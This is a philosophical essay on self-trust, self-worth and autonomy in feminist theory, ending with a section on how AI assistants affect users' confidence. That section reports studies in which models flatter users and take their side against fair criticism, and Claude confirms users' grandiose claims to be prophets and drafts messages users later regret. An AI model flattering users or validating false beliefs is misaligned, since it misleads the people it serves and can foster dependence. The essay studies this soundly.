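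McLeod goes further, arguing that a society's institutions can coerce people in this way through their norms and stereotypes, without anyone intending it. This is harder to accept, since Campbell's definition mentions what the coercer wants, and stereotypes don't want anything. The physician in Benson's example wanted his wife to get well. If he coerced her, then any doctor whose honest mistake makes a patient needlessly cautious also coerces that patient. It would be clearer to say that undermining a person's confidence can do as much damage as coercion.

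McLeod doesn't need the word for her main purpose. She thinks standard theories portray people who lack autonomy as neurotic, self-deceived or weak-willed, as if the fault lay in them. But there may be nothing wrong with the will of a woman who defers to her doctor because people have always told her she can't make decisions.

### The canoe

McLeod doesn't think that just any self-trust is enough for autonomy. Autonomy involves directing one's life by some sort of plan, however loose, and she compares this to directing a canoe through a maze of rocks. She isn't directing the canoe if it swerves into the rocks, or if a strong current carries it smoothly through. The second case illustrates her view that a man who achieves his goals mostly because of his privilege is only minimally self-directed.

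McLeod argues that a person needs some knowledge of what she can do, how committed she is to her goals, and whether those goals are really hers in order to steer her life. Her self-trust must therefore be justified most of the time, meaning that the processes that produce and sustain it tend to represent her reliability accurately. McLeod calls an attitude well-grounded if it is in fact accurate. Autonomy does not require self-trust to be well-grounded, because nobody has perfect self-knowledge, and an autonomous person can have lazy days and make some bad decisions.

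These processes depend partly on other people. McLeod cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues that introspection can't reveal some common conditions that distort how people see themselves. One of his examples is being emotionally well-adjusted, which tends to come with more optimism than the facts support. So people need feedback from others, but not everyone gets equally good feedback. McLeod refers to classroom studies in which teachers tended to encourage men's analytic abilities more than women's. A woman in such a class who reasons as well as a male classmate has worse evidence of her ability.

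McLeod's example of self-distrust is Eve, a pregnant woman who doesn't trust herself to make moral decisions about her care. She asks her obstetrician what he would do at every decision, and then does it. Suppose everyone she knows thinks women are bad at such decisions and has never let her practise, so she really is bad at them. Her distrust is then accurate, but unjustified if people would have told her the same thing however good she was. Suppose instead that the people around Eve usually give her honest feedback and she usually judges herself well, but her partner is secretly deceiving her. Her distrust may then be justified even though it is mistaken.

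McLeod draws an awkward consequence from this. If sexism damaged most women's ability to make moral decisions, sexist feedback about that ability would become reliable, and their self-distrust would be justified. But McLeod also holds that too much self-distrust undermines autonomy even when it is justified, so she isn't committed to saying that such women are doing well.

She can therefore address how much the physician's wife should have trusted herself. If the medicine of the time was generally unreliable about passionate women, the wife's self-distrust was unjustified, though she could not have known it. If her husband's diagnosis was an unusual mistake in a generally reliable science, her self-distrust may have been justified. In either case, she distrusted herself too much to be autonomous. Perry notes that the distinction is more useful for deciding how to help, because a woman who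 receives bad feedback needs different help from one who lacks a skill.

The canoe example doesn't quite support McLeod's conclusion, however. The canoe hits the rocks if the paddler is wrong about her strength, no matter how good her reasons were for trusting it. If self-direction means actually getting somewhere, it requires accurate self-trust, not only justified self-trust. Reliable processes usually produce accurate attitudes, so justified self-trust is usually accurate, but it can be wrong when someone is deceiving her. McLeod would then have to decide whether a woman who misjudges herself through no fault of her own is still directing herself.

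### Facts that a person cannot check

McLeod argues that reliable processes are enough to justify a person's self-trust, even if she can't tell that the processes are reliable or that her self-trust is justified. McLeod is replying to Keith Lehrer, who argued in his book *Self-Trust* that someone who isn't autonomous can't be worthy of her own trust, because she can't tell whether her evaluations are any good.

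Suppose Ines and Rosa are equally good at business, and each trusts herself to run a shop. Ines's teachers praised her because her work was good, while Rosa's teachers praised everybody. Both women think carefully before they act, and both shops do well. Rosa's self-trust seems unjustified, but it would be strange to conclude that only Ines governs herself.

McLeod has a partial reply, because justification also depends on what sustains an attitude. Once Rosa has customers, they will give her better feedback than her teachers did, and her self-trust may become justified. But if she lived among people who always flattered her, she might never find out that her evidence was worthless.

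Christman's test can also make a person's autonomy depend on facts she doesn't know, such as that a hypnotist gave her a desire, so this fault is not unique to McLeod's theory. But the hypnotist has interfered with what his victim wants, whereas Rosa's teachers gave her a high opinion of herself and she still decides what to do with it.

McLeod's discussion of misinformation raises a similar problem. Joanne, another IVF patient she describes, had coped with many difficult situations and trusted herself to cope with IVF, but found it so stressful that she almost packed up and left. McLeod says that Joanne's choice might not have been fully autonomous, since it had extreme consequences that she did not expect. She says much the same about Lee's decision to enter her programme. Lee decided without enough information and ended up with a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress.

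Another woman might have known as much as Joanne, made the same choice for the same reasons, and found the treatment easy. If only Joanne's choice was less than fully autonomous, autonomy depends on luck. If both choices were less than fully autonomous because the women lacked information, so are many people's decisions to marry, emigrate or have a first child. McLeod can say that autonomy comes in degrees and that we should assess it over a long period. This milder conclusion still implies that Joanne governed herself less well because she didn't know what IVF would be like.

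A better explanation of why information matters so much in these cases is that a patient has a complaint against a clinic that withholds what she needs in order to consent. McLeod reports that most Canadian IVF clinics at the time did not publish their own live birth rates and instead quoted national or global figures, which were often higher. A patient who received those figures has such a complaint, but someone who was simply wrong, without being misled, does not. One can therefore insist that clinics tell patients the truth without holding that everyone who is mistaken about her options lacks autonomy.

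McLeod adds that people must form their self-trust autonomously. If a woman trusts herself only because an admired friend tells her what to think about herself, she isn't autonomous, even if the friend is right. Autonomy and self-trust then require each other, and McLeod compares them to interdependent organisms. The comparison describes well how a person grows up, since a little self-trust can lead to a small independent decision, which gives her grounds for a little more self-trust. As a definition, though, it is circular, because we would already have to know whether she was autonomous to know whether her self-trust was of the right kind.

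This gradual process also matters for people recovering from abuse. McLeod says a person can cultivate trust in herself before she has much evidence that she deserves it, for instance by spending time with people who remind her of her good points. A survivor may have to begin this way. If self-trust counted toward autonomy only once it was justified, the first decisions she made despite her doubts would not count at all.

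### Does every autonomous decision have a moral side?

McLeod defines self-trust partly in terms of moral integrity and says autonomy requires self-trust, so she has to hold that every autonomous decision has a moral dimension. Diana Meyers, whose work on the skills of autonomy McLeod otherwise uses extensively, disagrees. Meyers distinguishes moral autonomy, which is regulating one's conduct by one's own sense of moral responsibility, from personal autonomy, which covers a wider range of choices. Whom to marry is ordinarily a personal matter, but it becomes a moral one if, for example, a woman has encouraged a man to think she would accept him.

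McLeod replies that Meyers overlooks duties to oneself, although Meyers accepts that they exist. A person owes it to herself to be true to her needs and desires, and whether she does so usually depends a good deal on whom she marries. McLeod makes the same point about two of Meyers's examples. Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, struggles to escape her husband's emotional control. Robert Conway, in Frank Capra's film *Lost Horizon*, has a successful diplomatic career that doesn't suit him, and admits that he lacks the nerve to be anything else. Meyers says that Conway's life is out of harmony with his true self. McLeod agrees, but thinks that by living this way he fails to take moral responsibility for himself.

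Some choices, such as having spaghetti for dinner, don't normally involve any duty. McLeod says it is out of place to ask whether these choices are autonomous, since autonomy matters for giving people's lives direction and helping to free them from oppression. She accepts the surprising implication that a physician who intimidates a patient into waiting another half an hour when he would prefer to go home hasn't violated his autonomy if the choice is purely personal, though the physician may have wronged him in another way.

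That is hard to believe, because control over a person is often control over small things. The Deferential Wife wears the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he prefers. None of these choices matters much by itself, but a woman who never made any of them for herself would have lost much of her independence. McLeod could reply that the choices become important when added up, but then each of them must already have had something to do with autonomy.

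McLeod's account also has difficulty with immoral people. A professional burglar may plan carefully, rely on his judgement and live exactly as he wants. If he has no moral commitments, he can't have self-trust in McLeod's sense, so on her account he can't be autonomous. She could answer that he fulfils a duty to himself by standing up for what he values. But if that is enough to give burglary a moral dimension, almost anyone who follows his own values will satisfy the requirement, and the dispute with Meyers is mostly about words.

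Meyers offers a simpler condition, resolve, which is a person's determination to act on her own judgements. It can apply to something as unimportant as getting good at a video game. Resolve explains what Lee needed in the operating room at least as well as moral integrity does. But McLeod's condition has one advantage, because it explains why Lee might feel afterwards that she had let herself down and not merely that she had failed to get what she wanted.

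### Too much self-trust, and the wrong kind

Govier and McLeod both say that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy. *Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy*, a recent article in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, agrees that either too much or too little can undermine it.

The case against too little self-trust is stronger than the case against too much. When Marta stops relying on her own judgement, her brother or somebody else will decide for her. If she instead trusts herself too much, ignores the bank manager and goes bankrupt within a year, the mistake is her own, and people usually think they should let an autonomous adult make that kind of mistake. Excessive self-trust seems to threaten autonomy mainly when it makes a person easy to manipulate or so sure of herself that she stops reflecting.

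The article also distinguishes trust that depends on a social role from more general kinds. People often trust one another in a particular role, such as doctor or teacher, and they can trust themselves in the same way. This might help to explain Lee's case. As a nurse, she may well have trusted herself to speak up for a frightened patient, but in the operating room she was the patient. A person could have plenty of self-trust in one role and very little in another, so asking how much she has overall would be misleading.

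The kind of self-trust may matter as well as the amount. The philosopher Alessandra Tanesini distinguishes arrogant, timid and servile self-trust. For example, an arrogant patient is sure of his own diagnosis because he can't bear to be wrong. A timid patient has a fairly good idea of what is wrong with her but keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish. A servile patient may rely heavily on her own judgement, but she uses it to work out what the doctor would like to hear.

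The Deferential Wife could be like the servile patient. She may be excellent at guessing which friends her husband wants to see and which dress he will admire, and she may trust herself completely in these matters. McLeod thinks an autonomous person must stand up for her own needs and values, so she would have a reason to deny that this self-trust makes the wife autonomous. Govier would have to ask whether the wife ever relies on her judgement about anything else.

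## Do these conditions really leave the content of preferences alone?

If an autonomous person must stand up for her own needs, as McLeod thinks, then wanting above all to serve another person seems to disqualify someone from being autonomous. By definition, a weak substantive account should not disqualify people because of what they want. Procedural theorists make stronger claims to neutrality. Kristinsson's *The Limits of Neutrality* (2000) quotes Gerald Dworkin's claim that the autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner", and Christman's claim that a person could autonomously form any desire, however evil or slavish.

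### A plain test

Neither Benson nor McLeod offers a way to check whether a condition leaves the content of preferences alone, but a simple test will do. A theory restricts content if there is some preference that nobody could hold while having the attitude to themselves that the theory requires. Otherwise, it leaves content alone.

The test concerns what is possible, even if it is unlikely. People who think they are fit to run their own lives will rarely ask others to do it for them, so a self-worth condition will make some preferences rare among autonomous people. But it doesn't rule those preferences out, just as requiring pilots to have good eyesight makes elderly pilots rare without excluding anyone for their age.

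Someone who prefers routine work can easily meet these conditions. Pavel packs boxes in a warehouse, likes knowing what each day will bring, and has twice turned down a promotion. He would happily explain this to anyone with a right to ask, and he trusts himself to live as he thinks best. His coworker Karl has turned down the same promotion because his father always told him he was stupid, and he assumes that other people should make the decisions. Karl may fail both Benson's condition and McLeod's, but not because of what he wants, since Pavel wants the same job.

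A vow of obedience is a harder case. Agnes joins a religious order and promises to obey her superior, who sends her to teach in a school she dislikes. When her sister asks why she went, Agnes says that she gave her word and would give it again. She is speaking for herself, so Benson can count her as autonomous.

Kristinsson is less permissive. He argues that people who defer uncritically are not exercising their capacity for autonomy. He compares Abraham, who was ready to sacrifice his son at God's command, with Fatma, an imaginary woman whose character is unconditionally obedient. Abraham believes that God's judgement is infallible, and therefore that a command must be right even when it seems wrong to him. This reasoning connects his obedience to the rest of his values, and Kristinsson allows that Abraham may have autonomously decided not to act autonomously whenever he and God disagree.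 Fatma also reflects, but only on her idea of herself as submissive, which she takes to mean that she should ignore everything else she values.

Kristinsson also gives a more ordinary example, the American Medical Association's 1847 code of ethics, which said that a patient's obedience to her physician should be "prompt and implicit" and that she should never let her own crude opinions interfere. In Kristinsson's view, a patient who follows this advice doesn't autonomously consent to any particular treatment. At most she consents to keep her own agency out of the choice.

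The last preference is a wish to have no say in one's own life. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, asks how a concept of choice can explain "the choice not to choose". Suppose Tomas wants his brother to decide permanently where Tomas lives, what work he does and whom he sees. Tomas thinks he would decide these things quite well himself, but he finds deciding tedious, and he can defend the arrangement at length. He can want to give up this authority while being sure that he has it, so he meets Benson's condition when he makes the choice.

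The trouble comes ten years later, when a neighbour asks Tomas why he never visits his mother and he says that his brother hasn't sent him. If he no longer thinks the question is his to answer, he no longer meets Benson's condition. Kristinsson remarks that even if someone could autonomously decide to have a lobotomy, the operation would still destroy his autonomy. Similarly, Benson can allow a person to wish to have no say, while denying that he will still govern himself once he gets his wish.

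So Benson's condition passes the test for preferences, since it lets people want anything for their lives, but it does rule out at least one belief about values. A person who believes she is unfit to speak for herself can't meet the condition, because it requires her to believe the opposite. Benson could fairly reply that he openly builds in this normative requirement.

This may explain part of a disagreement about normative competence. Benson denied that requiring an ability to recognise norms restricts what a person may prefer. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, classes theories that require such abilities among those that place substantive constraints on autonomous "preferences and attitudes". Benson and Knutzen disagree more about preferences than about attitudes.

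### McLeod on plans of subjection

McLeod's account fails the test. In her thesis, she calls it substantive, meaning that it restricts the beliefs, values and desires an autonomous person can act on. She argues that what a person truly desires must reflect her moral worth, since "life plans that endorse one's own subjection are incompatible with autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with the weak theorists because she requires a moral attitude to oneself, but a strong theorist could make the same claim about life plans. That claim seems to exclude Tomas whatever he thinks of himself, and it may exclude Agnes.

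McLeod's best reply is that the restriction on the content of preferences follows from the attitude she thinks autonomy requires. She holds that autonomous people must appreciate their own moral worth, and that this means standing up for what they value and desire. Someone who plans to live in subjection presumably lacks that appreciation, and her plan is only a sign of this.

But a plan to submit can be a misleading sign of how someone regards her own worth. Agnes may think herself the equal of her superior, and of the pope, and obey because she hopes that obedience will cure her vanity. McLeod could say that Agnes's plan isn't one of subjection, but then only Agnes's attitude to herself matters, and the remark about life plans adds nothing. Or McLeod could insist that nobody who plans to submit appreciates her own worth, whatever she says and however she behaves, which would make McLeod's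 account a strong substantive one.

McLeod compares self-direction to steering a canoe, which gives her a reason to require accuracy about one's skills and commitments. But a paddler who thinks her own life matters less than her passenger's may still steer well, so the comparison doesn't show that self-direction requires true beliefs about one's moral worth.

### The student who can answer for herself

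Benson faces the opposite complaint, that his condition excludes too little. Stoljar starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, that a woman is not autonomous when her preferences come from oppressive and misguided norms of femininity she has absorbed. She then applies Benson's condition to his own example of the college student who works hard on her looks.

The student believes that the fashion industry's norms properly apply to her, and she can answer for what she does by those norms. If her roommate asks why she got up at six to straighten her hair, she can explain that she has an interview. Stoljar points out that she may have beauty treatments precisely to increase her sense of her own worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who have embraced oppressive norms often have the confidence to defend them to others. So the student can count as autonomous on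 Benson's account, although her case was one of his original reasons for thinking procedural theories miss something.

Benson's condition does cover some of the damage. The student regularly feels ashamed of herself, and on a bad day she might keep quiet in a seminar because she thinks someone who looks like her shouldn't attract attention. For that hour she has lost the sense that she is fit to act. But it is odd to say that she lacks autonomy when shame keeps her silent and has it when she gets up at six to satisfy the norm that made her ashamed. Stoljar would say that her autonomy has suffered in the second case too.

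Benson answers Stoljar in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's (2014) *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*. He admits he once held a view much like hers. He now thinks some women have strong reasons to accept even mistaken norms of femininity and can still make their decisions their own. Feminists often call for taking women's experiences seriously, and for Benson this includes respecting a woman's sense that she can speak for what she does. He thinks Stoljar brings self-government too close to the ability to discern what is true and good, which he calls orthonomy.

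He also wants to leave room for women who first accept traditional norms and later criticise them from within. This argument is less convincing, because Stoljar can reply that such a woman starts to govern herself in this matter when she starts to criticise. Benson himself says Stoljar allows that a person might be autonomous under a false norm if she could correct it, and the future critic may already be able to do so. The point about orthonomy is stronger. Like Garnett's objection to strong accounts, it raises the question of why a false belief about the importance of hair should be a defect of self-government in particular.

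The complaints against McLeod and Benson together form a dilemma. A weak theorist has to decide whether the standards by which a person judges herself fit must be good ones. If they needn't be, a woman can meet the theory's condition by confidently judging herself by norms that demean her, and the theory fails to explain a harm it was meant to explain. If they must be good, the theorist must reject some plans because they rest on bad standards, and the account is no longer weak. Benson acknowledges that his approach may seem too weak, since people's attitudes to themselves can be unfounded or come from processes that undermine autonomy.

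Benson's best reply is to accept that his condition misses much of what is wrong in the student's life, but deny that this is a fault. In the same chapter he tells Oshana that the concept of autonomy need not explain everything that is wrong with oppression. Because of beauty norms, the student spends money and loses sleep and peace of mind. People can object to this without claiming that she has stopped governing herself. The physician's wife is different because she no longer sees herself as having the standing to decide.

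With this reply, Benson can explain only part of the damage that led many feminists to take up the idea of autonomy.

McLeod could instead accept that she restricts content, but argue that the restriction is narrow. She excludes only plans that endorse a person's own subjection, and leaves people free to choose their career, religion or husband. Connecting such plans with self-government is also not arbitrary. One might say that a woman's self is missing from her decisions if she gives her own needs no weight. But the parents of a newborn sometimes give their own needs almost no weight for months, and they seem to be doing what they care about most. McLeod would have to explain why subjection differs from devotion without relying on the claim that subjection is morally worse.

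Benson's position seems easier to defend, because we have no reason to expect one concept to explain every harm of oppression. It will disappoint anyone who was already convinced that the student is not autonomous.

### Are the neutral theories neutral?

Proceduralists may take this dilemma as a reason to leave norms out of the definition. Benson argued in *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy* that theories that look neutral often have normative content too. His example is Meyers's theory, which describes autonomy as a competency made up of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. Meyers wants the theory to be neutral, and someone who exercises these skills may choose a plan that is immoral or bad for them. But she also holds that autonomy requires self-realisation, which nobody can achieve without self-respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia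 of Philosophy, Benson therefore thinks her theory has "weak normative substance".

Benson says only that self-respect is a normative value, so Meyers doesn't answer him by denying that it is a masculine or perfectionist one. She has a better defence if she treats self-respect as a cause of autonomy. A woman who doesn't respect herself may never ask what she wants, and so may never develop the skill of finding out. On this view, the skills alone define autonomy, and self-respect helps people acquire them. But if self-respect is part of exercising the skills well, Benson is right that Meyers's account relies on a normative value.

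Benson has a similar suspicion about Christman, who requires competence as well as authenticity. He says Christman's list of competences is broad and not fully specified, and seems to bring in substantive and relational requirements that Christman officially rejects.

Kristinsson reaches a related conclusion by asking about someone who prefers not to follow a theory's own procedure. On Dworkin's theory, a person might reflect on her desires and come to want never to reflect on them again. On Frankfurt's, she might wholeheartedly want a life of ambivalence. To stay entirely neutral, the theorist would have to say that she remains autonomous while living like this, because she chose it autonomously. Christman suggests something like this. Kristinsson thinks it would be a mistake, because each theory rests on an account of what it is for anyone to act autonomously, and it would be odd to call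 a person autonomous while she doesn't fit that account.

This puts Dworkin and Frankfurt in the same position as Benson when he considers Tomas. They can allow the wish to abandon the procedure, but they have good reason to deny that someone who has abandoned it is still governing herself. So perhaps no useful theory can be completely neutral, but some can still assume less than others. Requiring self-respect commits a person to a view of her own worth, while requiring her to reflect on her desires does not.

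### Do the conditions ask too much?

The case of the physician's wife makes a self-worth requirement attractive, but milder cases support it less. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* criticises procedural theories for relying too heavily on self-appraisal. It argues that minimal self-appraisal requirements face fatal counterexamples, while more robust ones are too demanding to match our intuitions about who is autonomous. It proposes that a person acts autonomously when her actions flow from her substantive commitments. The article targets rational reflection, but the same worry arises about self-worth, because people with firm commitments sometimes think very little of themselves.

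Religious humility is one example. Job spends much of the Book of Job demanding a hearing, but when God finally speaks, Job says that he is of small account and has no answer to give. He thinks God is entitled to question him, so he seems to fail Benson's condition. Benson could say that fitness to answer depends on who is asking. Job has plenty to say to his friends, and may lack self-worth only before God.

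That won't help a devout woman who believes that God may question everything she does. A better reply is that she thinks no human being could answer God adequately, so she doesn't regard herself as less fit than other people to run a human life. The physician's wife, by contrast, believes that she in particular is unfit. This difference seems important, but Benson's definition doesn't compare a person's competence with anyone else's. He would need to add that comparison or say that the relevant demands are those of other people. McLeod has less difficulty here, since a woman who deplores her own conduct can still appreciate her moral worth because she believes that God loves her.

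Depression raises a different problem, because a depressed person may fail Benson's condition even though she reasons well enough to meet Buss's. Suppose Helen is depressed and wakes most mornings feeling worthless. She still compares two treatments sensibly, chooses one, and refuses to move in with her sister. It would be wrong to conclude from her feelings of worthlessness that the refusal isn't her own.

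Benson's later work on taking ownership suggests a reply, since Helen still treats herself as answerable when she makes the decision and argues with her sister about it. Self-worth in this sense can survive a bad mood. But if Helen has it simply because she makes and defends decisions, it is hard to use a lack of self-worth to explain why the physician's wife stopped making them.

People who act bravely while thinking little of themselves are a bigger problem for McLeod. Jan lives in an occupied country and hides a refugee family in his cellar. He considers himself a coward and expects he would talk if the police arrested him, so he has asked the family not to tell him their real names. He has no doubt that it is up to him whom he hides, and he could explain himself to anyone entitled to ask, so he meets Benson's condition. But he lacks the optimism McLeod requires, because he doubts he will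 stand by the commitment that matters most to him.

McLeod says that people sometimes need to distrust themselves to preserve their autonomy, and Jan's precaution is a good example. But she also says that a person who distrusts himself most of the time can't be autonomous, even if the distrust is justified, and the occupation may last for years. She could answer that Jan trusts himself to carry food to the cellar each night and to say nothing at work. He does, but this answer makes the requirement much weaker. A person would need only enough trust in himself to do the next thing he has decided on, and could doubt the rest of his character.

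### Who may overrule her?

Whichever condition is right, some people will fail it, and many of them will be people others already treat badly. Calling them non-autonomous may invite someone to take over their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that related charges of disrespect are especially strong when Western theorists discuss the preferences of women outside the West.

Friedman holds that people must be autonomous to be entitled to live free of domination by others. Christman holds that only autonomous agents can be genuine participants in democratic practices, so an overly restrictive theory would exclude people whom a democracy ought to hear. If both are right, the physician's wife, who lost her confidence because of bad medicine, might also lose her claim to a political voice.

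Benson replies in Veltman and Piper's volume that these critics tie respect too closely to acting autonomously. A woman who acts against her deepest values in a moment of weakness still has the capacity for autonomy. A man who has lost some of that capacity through illness may regain it with modest help. Both keep a claim to respect as agents, because respect has many grounds and most of them come in degrees. Benson adds that an overly inclusive theory has political drawbacks of its own. If the wife counts as fully autonomous, it becomes harder to see that her husband's treatment has wronged her.

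Oshana's judgement of Shirin Ebadi supports Benson's point about respect, although Benson rejects the judgement. Ebadi is an Iranian jurist and women's rights campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Oshana says that she fundamentally lacks autonomy because the Iranian state took away many of her political rights and her livelihood as a lawyer and judge. Someone could accept this without thinking that Ebadi needs another person to make her decisions, and would naturally conclude that the state should restore her rights and livelihood.

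It also helps that autonomy comes in degrees. McLeod follows Meyers in distinguishing minimally, medially and fully autonomous people. Someone is minimally autonomous if she has at least some disposition to consult herself and some ability to act on her own beliefs and desires. Most people harmed by oppression would qualify.

But treating autonomy as a matter of degree doesn't by itself protect people from interference. A relative or an official may grant that a woman has some autonomy but conclude that her wishes should count for somewhat less. To prevent this, a theorist needs a separate standard for interference, and Narayan offers one. She would treat a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her. This standard suits Narayan's aim of limiting the state's power to interfere, even if it overlooks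 much of what oppression does.

Suppose a woman refuses an operation because she thinks the hospital bed should go to someone who matters more. She understands the risks, nobody has threatened her, and she isn't seriously depressed. By Narayan's standard her refusal stands, and the surgeon may not operate. Benson's condition still gives him a reason to worry about it. He can come back the next day, ask again, and tell her the bed is hers if she wants it.

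Overruling her would also be a poor remedy for a lack of self-worth, since people often lose confidence when others decide for them. In her work on female genital cutting, Meyers instead recommends education programmes that invite women to explore their feelings about sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women in other cultures who share their religion. These programmes aim to strengthen women's skills of introspection and imagination while leaving the decision to them. A sceptic might ask whether anyone would call such a programme successful if every woman in it went on to choose cutting, but persuading a woman to think again is still very different from deciding for her.

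If these replies work, strong theorists can use them too. Stoljar can say that the student's beauty routine isn't autonomous and that nobody may stop her from following it. So the fear of paternalism gives no reason to prefer Benson's condition to Stoljar's. Benson still objects that Stoljar and Oshana make autonomy much rarer than it really is, and he thinks it matters whether ordinary adults can expect to achieve it. But that objection has less political force if people can lack autonomy without losing their claim to respect or their right to decide.

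## What do AI assistants do to users' confidence in their own judgement, and what are they told to do?

The physician's wife lost her trust in herself because a sincere adviser was wrong about her. Many people now take personal questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe personal advice and support as one of the most common uses of AI in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice.

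Suppose Vera asks an assistant whether to leave her fiancé. The conversation could lower her confidence in her judgement of people. It could inflate her confidence, as flattery does to the employee in Allen's example. Or she could do whatever the assistant recommends, about this and everything else, without changing her opinion of her own judgement. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

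### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One likely cause is that companies train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly, and people generally like agreement.

Earlier research mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues instead studied whether a model's replies endorse what the user has done. A reply can do this while disagreeing with what the user says. For example, if a man writes that he thinks he did something wrong, a reply that he did what was right for him contradicts his statement but still flatters him.

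The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was on average 47% higher than human advisers'. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. The third set described potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and 47% of the replies that clearly took a side endorsed the action.

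Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison reflects American norms, because the human advisers were mostly popular Reddit commenters and professional columnists. The models may also simply be more lenient than Reddit commenters. One way to check would be to give the models the other party's account of each quarrel too, since a sycophantic model would side with both parties.

Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants each read about a quarrel in which the forum thought the writer was wrong, then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. They imagined themselves as the writer and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Those who read a reply taking the writer's side rated themselves about two points more in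 the right and about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship.

In the second experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers modified one version of the assistant to be sycophantic and the other not to be. The differences were smaller but in the same direction, at about one point for being in the right and half a point for making amends. They changed little when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

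The half-point difference is modest and concerns what people said they would do. Both experiments also compare one assistant with another. The non-sycophantic reply in the first experiment disagreed with the writer, so part of the two-point gap may come from participants losing confidence when they read the disagreement. A group that read no reply would help separate this from the effect of flattery.

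Being sure that one was right in a quarrel is also different from self-trust. A man may admit that he was wrong to shout at his sister without doubting that he is fit to run his life. But Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can give people bad evidence about themselves, much as Rosa's teachers did by praising everybody. Self-trust based on such evidence would be unjustified in McLeod's sense.

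A further analysis found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. On Westlund's account of autonomy, this omission may be worse than the extra confidence, because people who hold themselves answerable need to hear from critics, and these users heard less about the critic most likely to have a fair complaint.

Real conversations contain more extreme cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns in them, using paraphrases of what users wrote instead of exact quotes.

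Some of these conversations risked giving users false beliefs, including about their own identity and abilities, most often because Claude validated what they already thought. In one group of conversations, users claimed to be prophets or divine beings, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the claims grew more elaborate with each reply. These users did not lack a sense of their own worth, so if something has gone wrong with their autonomy, Benson's condition can't explain it, just as it couldn't explain the case of Allen's flattered employee.

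### Handing decisions over

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This definition resembles the authenticity conditions in philosophical theories of autonomy, but also requires accurate beliefs. It concerns outcomes, so a person could be disempowered while keeping all her abilities and a high opinion of them.

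The definition also allows for harmless deference. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, so Agnes presumably wouldn't count as disempowered merely because she vowed to obey her superior.

A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, the rating is mild if a user asks whether to send a message now, and severe if she hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

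Severe ratings were rare. The most common, for false beliefs, applied to 0.076% of conversations. Those for value judgements and for actions were rarer, though each applied to more than 0.01%. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, and less than 1% of those had a moderate or severe rating of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have rated many conversations severe that a human rated moderate. They also say that their method doesn't give precise estimates.

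Some of the conversations about romance lasted 50 to 100 exchanges. Users asked what to write to someone they were dating, sent the suggested message with few or no changes, and came back for the next one. Claude's replies included emojis, what time to send the message, and estimates of the chances of success.

None of this requires a change in a person's confidence. One man may be happy with his own love letters and use Claude because it is quicker. Another may use it because he believes he always says the wrong thing. Both would get the same rating for actions, just as Pavel and Karl turned down the same promotion for different reasons.

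In 0.018% of cases, the conversation itself contained signs of harm. Users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so. The summaries include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Jane Mickelson said something similar about the weekend she spent pretending to be a man's wife. But a person who regrets ignoring her intuition evidently thinks it was worth following, so these users had not entirely stopped trusting themselves.

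Sharma and colleagues also mention two randomised trials of longer use, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being. In one, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people were quick to act on an AI's advice about their lives. People also follow advice from doctors and friends without depending on them, so to show dependence, a study would have to find that people struggle to decide without the adviser.

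Some of the Claude users did seem to struggle. Sharma and colleagues rated reliance separately, and the severe level describes a person who can't get through the day without the assistant. Users at this level worried about reaching the message limit and asked Claude about ordinary choices, such as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people, either because it was absent or they had rejected it.

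### Does anyone come to trust herself less?

Sharma and colleagues say that reliance can indicate "diminished trust in one's own judgment". A user who writes "I can't think for myself", as some did, seems to lack self-trust. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether she lost self-trust by using Claude or turned to Claude because she had already lost it. For example, a severely depressed woman might have asked her sister the same questions before AI assistants existed.

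The study found that conversations were more likely to have a potential for disempowerment when they showed more reliance or when the user was in distress. The same was mostly true when users treated Claude as an authority and wrote things like "you know better than me". These correlations suggest who may be at risk, but they do not show what caused the self-doubt.

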